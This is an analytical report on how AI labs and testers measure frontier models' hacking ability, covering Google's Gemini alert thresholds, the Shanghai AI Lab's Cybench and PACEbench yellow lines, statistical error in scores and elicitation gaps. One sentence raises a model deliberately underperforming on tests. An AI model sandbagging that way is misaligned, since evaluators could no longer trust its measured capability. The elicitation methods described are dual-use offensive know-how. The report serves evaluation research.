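In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard key-skills challenges, compared with 6 for the 2.5 generation. It used unintended shortcuts in two of the 11, but Google's experts counted them because they judged that the model could probably have solved both properly.

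Some of the rise may come from differences in how the models were tested. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro more steps and better tools, including web search, and warns against a strict comparison between models. It counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds, and the number of attempts has varied from 10 to 200. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 18% chance of solving the challenge in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. Gemini 3 Pro got 75 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 100, so that difference worked against the newer model.

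Google had expected these challenges to become too easy for its models and had already commissioned 13 harder ones from the same vendor. Each simulates a whole attack in several stages, such as reconnaissance, exploiting a flaw, mapping the network and exploiting a second flaw. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them from start to finish. Google decided that the model still met the alert threshold but had not reached the critical level.

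Google kept the alert tied to the old challenges but based its judgement about the red line on the new ones. In May, it had ruled out the critical level because the model failed the hard challenges. Once a model could solve nearly all of them, Google described them as testing only "individual bottleneck tasks" and based its case on a harder set. A critic could fairly call this moving the goalposts. In Google's defence, it had built the new set before the old one was exhausted, and real intrusions do require an attacker to chain several steps.

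The bigger problem is that the new score doesn't quite measure what the red line is about, which is how much cheaper an attack becomes for people who use the model. A model that completes three stages out of four scores zero on the new challenge, yet it could save a human attacker most of the work. Google said in May that a poor score on its older suite could rule out full automation but not uplift, because "humans could still be accelerated on attack phases not covered". The new set covers more kinds of attack, but because it counts only complete successes, it can still miss much of this uplift. Google's experts reviewed the results before deciding, so they may have given credit for partial progress that the score leaves out.

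All-or-nothing scoring also undermines the assumption of smooth progress, because steady improvement in the underlying skill can leave scores near zero for a while and then raise them suddenly. Suppose a challenge has four stages, the model has the same chance of passing each, and it gets 75 independent attempts. If it passes each stage 10% of the time, its chance of completing the challenge at least once is under 1%. At 20% per stage the chance is 11%, and at 40% it is 86%. With only thirteen challenges, chance also affects the score, so a zero does not show that a model is far from its first success.

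Google dropped the older suite at about the same time, saying it added little to the key-skills results. The suite's easy tier was saturated, but at the last published count, 12 of its 13 hard exercises were still unsolved. Google had used the suite only for the autonomy level, which it also dropped.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4

Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro and again reached the alert threshold, but remained below the critical level. Because earlier models had also reached the alert threshold, Google did extra testing, with and without the Deep Think mode. After accounting for the cost of running the model, Google found that it performed considerably worse with Deep Think, and even with a large computing budget, the Deep Think results did not suggest greater ability.

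The card gives no challenge counts, and Google refers readers to the previous model's report for more detail. So readers could not learn the most useful fact, which was whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had completed any of the 13 simulated attacks.

| Model | Challenges solved | Alert reached? | Critical level reached? | Google's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Older suite: 75/76 easy, 10/13 medium, 1/13 hard. Key skills: 6/8 easy, 11/28 medium, 4/12 hard | Yes | No | More frequent tests, faster work on safeguards |
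| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | Key skills: 5/8 easy, 13/28 medium, 4/12 hard | Already reached in March | No | Cyber tests repeated |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Key skills: 11/12 hard. Simulated attacks: 0/13 | Yes | No | Launch with misuse safeguards as a precaution |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | No counts in the model card | Yes | No | Extra tests, safeguards continued |

By the summer Google was describing the danger in stronger terms. In *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, Popa and Flynn (2026) called it a "global threat" that AI agents were getting better at finding vulnerabilities faster than defenders could fix them.

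With Gemini 4, Google changed how it released its models. It offered Gemini 4 Argon first to a select group of cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program, Kovacs (2026) reported on 1 October in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. Google said the model had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. The defenders got the model without cyber guardrails, and developers, businesses and consumers were to get it later, according to Zorz (2026) in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*.

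Gemini 4 Carbon followed four weeks later. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented it as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity skills. Constantin (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that defenders again had it first.

The staged releases don't show whether these models have crossed the red line. Under version 3.1, Google can give a model to a small number of trusted testers even if it has reached a critical level, and can skip the full capability assessment for that release, provided its internal reviewers accept the remaining risk. This gets a strong model to defenders quickly, but people outside Google may use the model before Google has tested whether it reaches the yellow line.

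Crossing the red line does not lead to a fixed response either. When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what rival models can do and how well their makers protect them. Google reasons that releasing its own model adds little risk if a similar one is already public with few safeguards. The safeguards required at the critical level can therefore weaken as rival models become as capable, even though the level's baseline is fixed.

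### Are tracked capability levels a second yellow line?

Version 3.1 added "tracked capability levels", which sit below the critical levels. They mark the point where a model could cause significant but not severe harm. Google has defined them only for weapons of mass destruction and for AI research and misalignment, so they don't yet cover cyber. It says it may add others.

Even where tracked levels exist, they work more like a lower red line than an alert threshold, which warns that a model may soon reach a critical level. A tracked level marks a smaller harm that matters in its own right. A model that reaches one needs proportionate safeguards and a review of the remaining risk before general release. Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, only at the critical level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, praises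 the tracked levels for managing risks before they become severe and recommends that other companies take similar approaches.

Cyber looks like a natural place for a tracked level. Damage from hacking varies widely in severity, and the AI-assisted extortion that Anthropic investigated in 2025 did significant harm, but nothing on the scale of a power grid failure. The autonomy level that Google dropped in 2025 covered some of these less severe attacks, since it concerned attacks on poorly defended organisations. A tracked cyber level could restore that coverage with lighter duties than the old critical level imposed.

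### An alarm that kept sounding

From March 2025 to February 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Deep Think, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro all reached the cyber alert threshold, and Google judged each to be below the critical level. One objection is that an alert triggered every time is uninformative, since it could not distinguish a model that solved 4 hard challenges from one that solved 11.

The published results fit at least three explanations for the eleven months of alerts. The margin between the alert threshold and the red line may have been much wider than one testing interval, or models may have approached the red line more slowly than Google feared. The red line may also have moved further away, since Google rewrote its definition and introduced harder tests during that time.

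Google's evaluations for biological and chemical weapons offer a hint about the third. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also reached the alert threshold for these weapons, and at first Google could not rule out that it had reached the critical level. Under the revised framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on one set of biology tests and about as well on a test of virology troubleshooting. Google says the new version of the framework is better calibrated to real-world harm. That may be true, but the change also shows that alerts can stop without the models becoming any less capable.

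Google acted after each alarm, which answers the objection. After the first, it tested more often, and it reran its cyber tests on the May update while skipping the other domains. It launched Gemini 3 Pro with filters and training meant to block concrete help with attacks while still allowing defensive work and the analysis of public exploits. It ran extra tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of these models had reached the critical level, so the safeguards came early, as they should with a yellow line.

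This reply answers half of the objection. After the first alert, Google could no longer clear the next model for cyber risk in advance and had to examine every model. Later alerts kept that requirement in force but gave no new information about how far models were from the red line. That information had to come from the 13 simulated attacks, for which Google did not announce an alert threshold. Google could have given this second test its own yellow line, such as an alert at the first completed attack, without relaxing anything the old alert required.

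The value of the early safeguards also depends on how well they work. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google says that internal and external teams continually try to break them, but gives no success rates for attacks on the cyber filters. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on how much cyber misuse the safeguards cover and how well they resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past them. Argon reached its first defenders almost seventeen months after the May 2025 card announced the first alarm, far more time than a margin of one testing interval guarantees.

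## The Shanghai AI Laboratory's coloured zones and the error in a test score

Google doesn't publish the score that triggers its cyber alert, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory published its own in July 2025, along with every model's result. Outsiders can therefore check how much of the gap between a model's score and the alert score could be due to chance. The alert score was 40% on a 40-task test. The best model solved 25% of the tasks, and the margin of error on that result was just large enough to reach 40%.

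### Zones set by a test score

The laboratory wrote its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. It then applied the framework to 18 models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025). A model in the green zone poses manageable risk, so its developer can deploy it routinely and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone the developer must strengthen its mitigations and control who gets the model. In the red zone the developer must suspend development, deployment or both until it has adequately reduced the risk.

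The laboratory decides what to test by describing each threat as a combination of environment, threat source and capability. For hacking, the environment might be a criminal's anonymised servers, a botnet of more than 50 machines, or a state's isolated facility with a private stock of zero-days. The threat source might be a criminal who wants to attack many targets cheaply, or a state-sponsored group. The capability is what the model needs to help that attacker in that setting, such as coding, reasoning and security knowledge. Red lines are the unacceptable outcomes of such combinations, and yellow lines are concrete scenarios that could lead to those outcomes.

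This is a sensible way to choose tests, but the laboratory's numerical cyber lines don't account for the environment or the attacker. They are based on a "safety score", which is 1 minus the model's score on a hacking test.

The laboratory says the 45-degree plot of Yang and colleagues guided its work. That plot counts better safeguards towards safety, but under the laboratory's measure a model can look safer only by being worse at hacking. The laboratory reports a trade-off between capability and safety, but because it measures safety this way, the finding mostly means that models good at coding and reasoning are also good at hacking.

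### Ten challenges out of forty

The laboratory used Cybench to assess the threat of a moderately knowledgeable attacker who uses AI to work faster. Cybench is a public set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks from four competitions. Each task includes the time the first human team took to solve it, which is a rough measure of difficulty.

The models worked in a sandbox running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. They had internet access and were given only the essential details of each task. Each model tried each challenge once, could submit up to three answers, and failed if the exchange passed 30 messages. The message limit may have lowered scores, since some attempts ended only because the model ran out of messages. Internet access may have raised scores if a model found a published solution.

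The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 solved the most challenges, 10 of the 40. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini solved nine each. In one sentence of its conclusions, the laboratory attributes the 25% score to a different DeepSeek model, V3, but its total of 90 successes adds up only if R1 solved ten.

Between them, the models solved only 11 of the challenges. Nine of these had taken the fastest human team about 11 minutes or less. Two models solved one that had taken 42 minutes, and only Qwen3-32B solved one that had taken 132 minutes. General knowledge of security was a poor predictor of success. Llama 3.1 8B answered 83% of the questions on a cybersecurity quiz correctly but solved no challenges.

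### Where the line came from

The laboratory put the yellow line at a safety score of 0.6, and a model that scores lower triggers the warning. A model that solves 16 challenges is exactly on the line, and one that solves 17 crosses it. The laboratory placed all the models in the green zone, on the safe side of the line.

The laboratory says it based the threshold on its "empirical evaluation results" and calls it a preliminary reference. It does not explain why it set the yellow line at 40% rather than 30% or 60%. Its red line is the ability to cause real-world destruction through cyber attacks, and it concedes that existing benchmarks are not comprehensive or realistic enough to test for that. Nobody can therefore say how far a score of 40% is from the red line, so the yellow line might give two years of warning or none.

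The laboratory also wrote that it could not rule out that frontier models had already crossed the yellow line, and advised their developers to strengthen mitigations as a precaution. This seems inconsistent with the green rating, but the laboratory was right to be cautious because it had not tested Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released that May. Claude Opus 4 has solved 15 challenges (38%) on Cybench's own leaderboard, two fewer than would trigger an alarm.

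### How far off could 25% be?

DeepSeek-R1 would probably have scored a little higher or lower than 25% on a different set of 40 challenges. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true success rate about 95% of the time.

The Wilson interval is a good method for small tests. Let p be the share of tasks solved and n the number of tasks, and let z be 1.96, the constant for 95% confidence. The interval runs from C − H to C + H, where

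C = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

H = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For DeepSeek-R1, p is 0.25 and n is 40:

C = (0.25 + 0.048) ÷ 1.096 = 0.272

H = 1.96 × √(0.00469 + 0.00060) ÷ 1.096 = 0.130

The interval is therefore 14.2% to 40.2%, and its upper end just touches the yellow line.

If DeepSeek-R1's true success rate were 40%, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) would be √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 40), or 7.7 percentage points. About 95% of results would then fall within 1.96 standard errors, or 15.2 points, of the true rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 15.0 points below the 40% line, so the data do not quite exclude a true rate of 40%. By an exact calculation, a model with that rate would solve ten or fewer of the 40 challenges about 3.5% of the time. That is unlikely, but anyone who tests 18 models should expect a few unlikely results.

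Many people use a simpler method, the normal approximation, which calculates the standard error at the observed score and extends the interval 1.96 standard errors either side. For ten out of 40, the interval is 11.6% to 38.4%, which would seem to clear the model. The approximation is less accurate near 0% and 100%, as the laboratory's lower scores show.

| Solved out of 40 | Model | Normal approximation | Wilson interval |
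|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0% to 0% | 0% to 8.8% |
| 2 | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | −1.8% to 11.8% | 1.4% to 16.5% |
| 7 | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 5.7% to 29.3% | 8.7% to 32.0% |
| 10 | DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% to 38.4% | 14.2% to 40.2% |

For a model that solves nothing, the normal approximation gives a margin of error of zero, as if 40 failures proved that the model could never succeed. This mistake is dangerous for a yellow line on a hard test, where scores near zero are common. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of Google's 13 simulated attacks, an even smaller set, and by the Wilson method that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 23%.

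DeepSeek-R1's score matters as a sign of what the model could do to other systems, so the error from the choice of tasks counts, even though it solved exactly ten of these 40 old competition problems. The Wilson interval is only an approximate guide to that error, because it treats the 40 as a random sample, whereas Cybench's makers chose them to cover a wide range of difficulty.

### What it would take to shrink the error

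To keep the error within E either way, a tester needs roughly z² × p(1 − p) ÷ E² tasks. For a score near 25% and an error of five percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.1875 ÷ 0.0025, or about 290 tasks, seven times as many as Cybench has. A score near the 40% line requires about 370. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks, and realistic hacking tasks are slow and expensive to build.

Running the same tasks repeatedly is cheaper, but it removes only part of the error. With n tasks and K attempts at each, the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) is

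V/n + W/(nK)

where V is how much the model's success rate varies from task to task, and W is the average variance of a single attempt. Extra attempts shrink only the second term. If a model always solves the same ten challenges and always fails the other thirty, W is zero and a hundred runs would teach the tester nothing new. If it has a 25% chance at every challenge, V is zero, and four runs would halve the error.

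The laboratory's results look closer to the first case. Twenty-nine of the challenges were not solved by any model, and DeepSeek-R1 solved ten of the other 11. Repeated runs would still have been useful to show whether a failure was bad luck or a real limit.

Related tasks also provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. Two Cybench challenges are called Noisy CRC and Noisier CRC, and a model that can solve one probably has a better chance than usual of solving the other. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks in each related group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group.

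If each of Cybench's four competitions had supplied ten tasks and ρ were only 0.1, the divisor would be 1.9, and the 40 tasks would count as about 21 independent ones. The interval for a score of 25% would run from 11% to 46%, well past the yellow line. The value of 0.1 is made up, and four competitions are too few to estimate the real value reliably.

Even if every task were independent, a 40-task test would often put a model on the wrong side of the 40% line. A model with a true solve rate of 45% would solve 16 or fewer tasks, and so trigger no alarm, about a third of the time. A model with a true rate of 35% would solve 17 or more, triggering a false alarm, about one time in five. The Wilson interval contains 40% for every result from 10 to 22 tasks solved, so a score in that range isn't enough to place a model confidently above or below the line.

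To be confident that a model was below the line, a developer would therefore have to act once it had solved ten, rather than 17. That is a margin of 15 points, before any allowance for lead time or weak elicitation.

### Switching on reasoning

Several of the models can either answer directly or reason step by step first. Qwen3-32B solved two challenges (5%) with reasoning off and seven (17.5%) with it on. The smaller Qwen3-8B went from none to two, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only from eight to nine.

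Qwen3-32B faced the same 40 challenges both times, so only those with different results help show whether reasoning had an effect. The evidence would be strongest if reasoning kept both earlier successes and added five more. Even then, if the setting made no difference, all five would favour the same setting one time in 16, so this comparison alone doesn't establish a real effect. The evidence is stronger across the models together, because reasoning helped in all three pairs. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba built on Qwen2.5, also solved four challenges, compared with one for the ordinary version of the same size.

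If the effect is real, a user can add 12.5 points to a model's score by changing a setting. The best model in the test was only 15 points below the yellow line, so a developer who tests a model only in its weaker mode could miss a gain that would cover most of that margin. Better tools and larger budgets can raise the score further.

### A harder test and a lower score

The laboratory had a second yellow line, for models that attack without human help. It built a test called PACEbench with 15 scenarios based on known vulnerabilities. Nine involved a single flaw, three involved several machines, some or all of them vulnerable, one required a chain of break-ins across two networks, and two added a firewall. A model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in five attempts.

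The yellow line was a score of 0.5, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest with 0.417. No model completed the chained attack or got past the properly configured firewall. But the chained attack alone was worth 0.2, more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's remaining margin, so completing it once would have put the model over the line.

In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues expanded PACEbench to 32 scenarios in version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*: 17 single flaws, seven multi-machine networks, five chained attacks and three targets behind up-to-date firewalls. They shifted weight from single flaws to networks and chains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.335, followed by GPT-5.2 at 0.280. The researchers found that models that could exploit a flaw on its own often failed when the vulnerable machine was among harmless ones, because they had trouble working out which to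 attack.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is newer and stronger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet it scored lower because the test was harder. A yellow line left at 0.5 would therefore have required more skill in February than in July. Anyone who makes a test harder has to recalculate its yellow line, for instance by running some of the same models on both versions.

Liu and colleagues write that no model beat any of the firewalls, but their results table gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 a score of 0.333 in that category. The laboratory's web summary, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, contains the same contradiction. Without those points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have scored 0.268. Some models also score 0.067 or 0.133 on the five chained attacks, which would be impossible if each attack counted as 0 or 1, so the table probably includes partial credit. These differences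 are smaller than the gap to the 0.5 line, but they would matter for a model close to it.

The February update also describes a mitigation in which one AI agent attacks a system, a second patches what the first found, and the two repeat the process. By the fifth round, the stronger models' patches stopped the attack and kept the service running in at least 90% of cases. A developer could start this work as soon as a model crosses a yellow line.

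### When a test is nearly solved

Liu and colleagues gave no new Cybench scores but summarised the earlier finding that models hit a "distinct capability ceiling" on the harder challenges. By then, that ceiling had largely gone. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models they tested, had solved 22 of 40 challenges (55%) on the Cybench leaderboard. Anthropic released the model in September 2025, about two months after the Shanghai laboratory published its line. Even that score has a Wilson interval of 39.8% to 69.3%, so it does not clearly show that the model crossed the line.

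The doubt ended soon after, when Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, succeeded in 89% of its attempts. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the April 2026 model solved every challenge on all ten attempts, and Anthropic now considers the test saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models. Scores rose from 55% to 100% in just over six months. Some of the gain may come from differences in how testers set up the models. The leaderboard has Claude Sonnet 4 at 35%, while the Shanghai laboratory measured 22.5% without reasoning.

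Once the leading models solve every task in Cybench, a 40% line puts all of them in the yellow zone permanently, and it has the same weakness as Google's repeated alerts. A model that can barely solve Cybench's hardest task and one that can break into a bank both score 100%. Statistics cannot distinguish the two models, because the test doesn't include the tasks that would separate them.

David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that his company had already judged public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" by the last quarter of 2025. He wanted tests of longer attacks that also measure the effort and cost involved. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, a newer test, uses real systems with their defences switched on, plants no vulnerabilities and gives the model no hints about where to look. Anthropic highlighted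 its Mythos 5.1 model's results on tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

Models' scores can also bunch together on newer tests. Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026) is, despite its name, a separate test of finding and patching bugs. In November 2026, its top nine models scored within six points of each other. The leader scored 80% at $3.66 per test, while MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75% at five cents. All nine would cross a yellow line set at 70%, but a line at 78% would separate them largely by small differences that might be due to chance.

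The yellow line would be better tied to the difficulty of the tasks a model solves than to the share it solves. Cybench makes this possible because it includes human solving times. A developer could set the yellow line where a model first reliably solves tasks that took the fastest team more than an hour, then apply the same rule to a harder test when the old one becomes too easy. This would not determine where the red line goes, but adding or removing easy tasks would no longer change what the yellow line means.

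An old line can still be useful for models behind the frontier. When a cheap or freely downloadable model first passes 40% on Cybench, many more people can use that level of skill. The Shanghai laboratory's top scorer, DeepSeek-R1, was one of 13 open-weight models in its test. If a better test had shown that R1 was in the yellow zone, "controlled deployment" would have been impossible, because anyone could already download it. For such models, the yellow line has to trigger action before release, and a model whose error bar reaches the line has to be treated as having crossed it.

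Concordia AI has since addressed this problem with the Chinese developer Z.AI in a separate framework for such models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Concordia also runs a platform that monitors the risks of leading models, and its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported in August 2026 that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold.

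## Experiments on how far cyber tests underestimate a model

More tasks make a test score more precise, but the score still measures only what the model did with the instructions, tools and computing power the testers gave it. A model that breaks into a practice system has the necessary skill, unless it memorised the solution, but one that fails might have succeeded with a different setup. The score is therefore a lower bound on ability, and a yellow line has to be far enough below the red line to allow for ability the testers missed.

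Testers can miss ability in several ways. Poor instructions, missing software or a setting such as switched-off reasoning can hold back a capable model. A single attempt will usually miss a skill that works one time in five. Testers also cap the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), so a run may end before the model has finished. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, sometimes brings out ability that no prompt does. A model may also refuse the task, which counts as a failure even though an attacker might get round the refusal. For this reason, AISI tests with some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*. Finally, a model could underperform deliberately, and testers would struggle to distinguish this from inability.

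### Four scores on one benchmark

InterCode-CTF consists of 100 hacking exercises from a practice site for high-school students. In 2023 its makers reported that GPT-4 solved 40 of them. Google DeepMind solved 24 of 81 with Gemini 1.0 in March 2024, and an agent called EnIGMA solved 72 of 100 that September. In December, researchers at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported solving 81 of 85 without elaborate engineering (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*).

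The four teams used different models and left out different exercises, so the rise from 40% to 95% doesn't isolate the effect of elicitation. Palisade's own runs come much closer. With the benchmark's original agent, which allowed ten actions and showed the model only its last few results, GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 exercises in one attempt each. With ten attempts it solved 43. Palisade then gave it the full history of its work, more tools and more turns, and had it write out its reasoning before each action and make a plan. With five attempts GPT-4o now solved 79. (The headline 81 used a second model, o1-preview, for the planning.)

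The same model, unchanged, solved 53 more exercises. Extra attempts under the original design accounted for only 17 of them, so the redesign accounts for at least 36. The reasoning method had been public since 2022.

When Turtayev and colleagues removed one part of the design at a time, the number of exercises solved fell by two to eight. The improvements overlap, so omitting one still gives a fairly accurate score, but omitting all of them cuts the score to a third. Under the original design, GPT-4o scored lower than the older GPT-4, which solved 40 exercises in one attempt, so a tester relying on that design would have concluded that hacking ability was declining.

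Some of the success may come from memory. The agent occasionally submitted the answer to a different exercise, and when the researchers told it to guess without working on the exercises, it got nine right, though seven of those were probably easy. They suspect that the training data included part of the benchmark. But memory would also raise the weak score, and it is unlikely to explain a difference of 53.

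### Thirty-six dollars of computing

Palisade's researchers improved the agent by hand. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied how far an attacker could get without outside expertise, using only the model and a small computing budget. They allowed eight hours of computing on one H100, a data-centre chip, at a total cost of less than $36. The model was Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, which anyone can download.

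The researchers tried five ways to improve the agent: more attempts, longer attempts, instructions that the model rewrote after each failure, fine-tuning on the model's own successes, and a workflow that the model redesigned itself. On 36 InterCode exercises reserved for testing, the basic agent succeeded 58% of the time in a single attempt. Rewriting the instructions worked best within the budget, raising the success rate to above 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%. It took only one extra step per attempt.

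Fine-tuning the model on only 33 of its own successful runs, for five passes, improved its results on exercises it had never seen. After ten passes, its solutions became less varied, which hurt its results when it had many attempts. Letting the model redesign its own workflow also helped, but inconsistently.

Most of the gains that take little compute depend on being able to retry. An attacker studying a copy of a program on their own machine can retry as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues therefore want the two situations assessed separately. For a yellow line about finding software flaws, it makes sense to count a success in any of many attempts. For one about breaking into a live, monitored network, the single-attempt success rate is a more accurate measure, because a score based on many retries would overstate the danger.

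When testing their own models, OpenAI allowed 12 attempts per exercise for o3 and Anthropic allowed 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but neither tried rewritten instructions, self-training or a redesigned workflow.

### Raising the token cap

Until late 2025, a larger token budget rarely changed a cyber score much, because models lost track of what they were doing and stopped making progress. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this had changed. AISI and the testing company Irregular found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

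*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a fuller analysis from June, used AISI's results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag exercises, with five runs per exercise and up to 50 million tokens per run. It also used results for five models on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens. When a model's working memory filled up, the software replaced the older part with a summary so that the run could continue.

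To check whether more tokens would still have helped, the researchers measured how much each model gained over the last doubling of its token budget. They counted a curve as flat if, at that pace, a tenfold increase would add less than one percentage point. None of the ten curves on the exercises was flat, so every score there was still a lower bound, even at 50 million tokens. On the range, three of the five models were still improving at the cap. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Claude Mythos Preview at a high one.

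AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how a larger token budget affects a model's time horizon, which is how long an expert would need for tasks the model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours, a sevenfold increase, or 2.8 doublings.

The cap has such a large effect because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that a model needs millions of tokens for a task that takes an expert an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. A low cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that resemble a red line. The Last Ones, a range that would take an expert about 20 hours, was never finished by a model on less than 30 million tokens. With a cap of 2.5 million, none of those models would have finished it.

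The 14-hour figure is rough. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that the longest task in the suite took 12 hours and only six took eight or more. Without the 2.5-million-token cap, AISI said, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon at all. AISI keeps the low cap and a simple agent so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. This is a sensible way to track a trend, but a developer who takes a threshold from such a test has to correct for the cap, and outsiders often don't know what the cap was. Of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked for their benchmarks, 42 gave no token limit.

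### Why one correction won't fit every model

If the shortfall were always the same size, a developer could measure it once and subtract it from then on. METR (2024), an early attempt to estimate how large this safety margin should be, found a reassuringly small shortfall. METR ran several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, only two of them hacking exercises. The raw model succeeded 5% of the time before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and 30% afterward. METR then added better tools and prompts, plus a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step, and the success rate rose to 38%. This last increase was not statistically significant.

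| Experiment | Weaker test | Stronger test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF (Turtayev and colleagues) | 31% | 93% | 62 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Coder on InterCode-CTF (Wei and colleagues) | 58% | Over 81% | Over 23 points |
| GPT-4 on mixed tasks (METR) | 30% | 38% | 8 points |
| Best models on cyber tasks (AISI) | About 2 hours | About 14 hours | Factor of 7 |

Part of the spread comes from different starting points. Palisade began with an agent that could barely see its own results, while METR began with a simple agent that worked properly. Palisade's exercises were also easy enough for a good agent to solve nearly all of them.

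METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, whereas the newer models in AISI's tests were still improving at 50 million. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget. For models from the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If that continues, the shortfall will grow by 0.6 doublings each time the horizon doubles on the low-budget test. After two doublings of the low-budget horizon, the shortfall would have grown from today's factor of seven to about 16. A correction worked out on last year's model will probably be too small for this year's.

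A developer also cannot use a correction worked out in another field. When McFadyen and colleagues allowed more computing than usual, scores rose by 12 points on a set of hard mathematics problems but by only 0.3 on a medical benchmark. More computing seems to help most where a model can check its own work, as it can in hacking by testing whether an exploit works.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), however, tested ten leading models and found that performance plateaued in longer runs. Running attempts in parallel also brought limited gains, because the models often failed to recognise which of their answers was right. Unlike the study, AISI used a method that compresses the model's working memory in its long runs, and it told the models when they had succeeded. These differences could explain the disagreement, but the plateau is still a good reason not to extend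 AISI's curves in a straight line to a billion tokens.

A model can also improve without changing its name. AISI received a later version of Mythos Preview some weeks after the first and has since reported results from it. The later version completed a cyber range that the first had never finished. A correction measured on the first version would have been out of date before most people had access to either version.

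### From a gain to a margin

To size the margin, a developer can run the same model on the same tasks twice, once in the routine way and once with the best effort a realistic attacker could make. Call the difference D, measured on whatever scale the yellow line uses. Let R be the red line, defined by what a determined attacker could get from the model, and A an allowance for improvements that people discover after release. The routine test should then trigger at

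Y = R − D − A

with further room for lead time and the error bar.

Each doubling subtracted from a time horizon halves it. Suppose the red line is a horizon of 20 hours at 50 million tokens. A routine test at 2.5 million tokens understates the horizon by a factor of seven, so a model at the red line would score 2.9 hours on that test. Allowing one more doubling for later improvements puts the yellow line at 1.4 hours. A developer who ran only the routine test and waited for a score of 20 hours would act far too late.

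Subtracting percentage points works badly when the shortfall is large. GPT-4o gained 62 points on InterCode-CTF, so for any red line below 62% the formula gives a yellow line below zero. The weak test is then useless as a warning, and the developer should run the strong one instead. D then covers only what the strong test still misses. Subtracting the full 62 points as well would count the same shortfall twice.

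D is itself uncertain. METR's two scores, 30% and 38%, were each uncertain by about six points. If the errors were independent, the gain could be from about zero to 16 points. The lack of statistical significance therefore doesn't justify a margin of zero, and a cautious developer would allow for a gain near the top of that range.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure all such gains on one scale. The paper estimates how much more training computation a model would need to improve as much without the enhancement. If a model with a new tool matches a model trained with five times the computation, the tool has a "compute-equivalent gain" of five. Most of the enhancements studied had gains above five, and some had gains above 20, while the fine-tuning involved typically cost less than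 1% as much as the original training.

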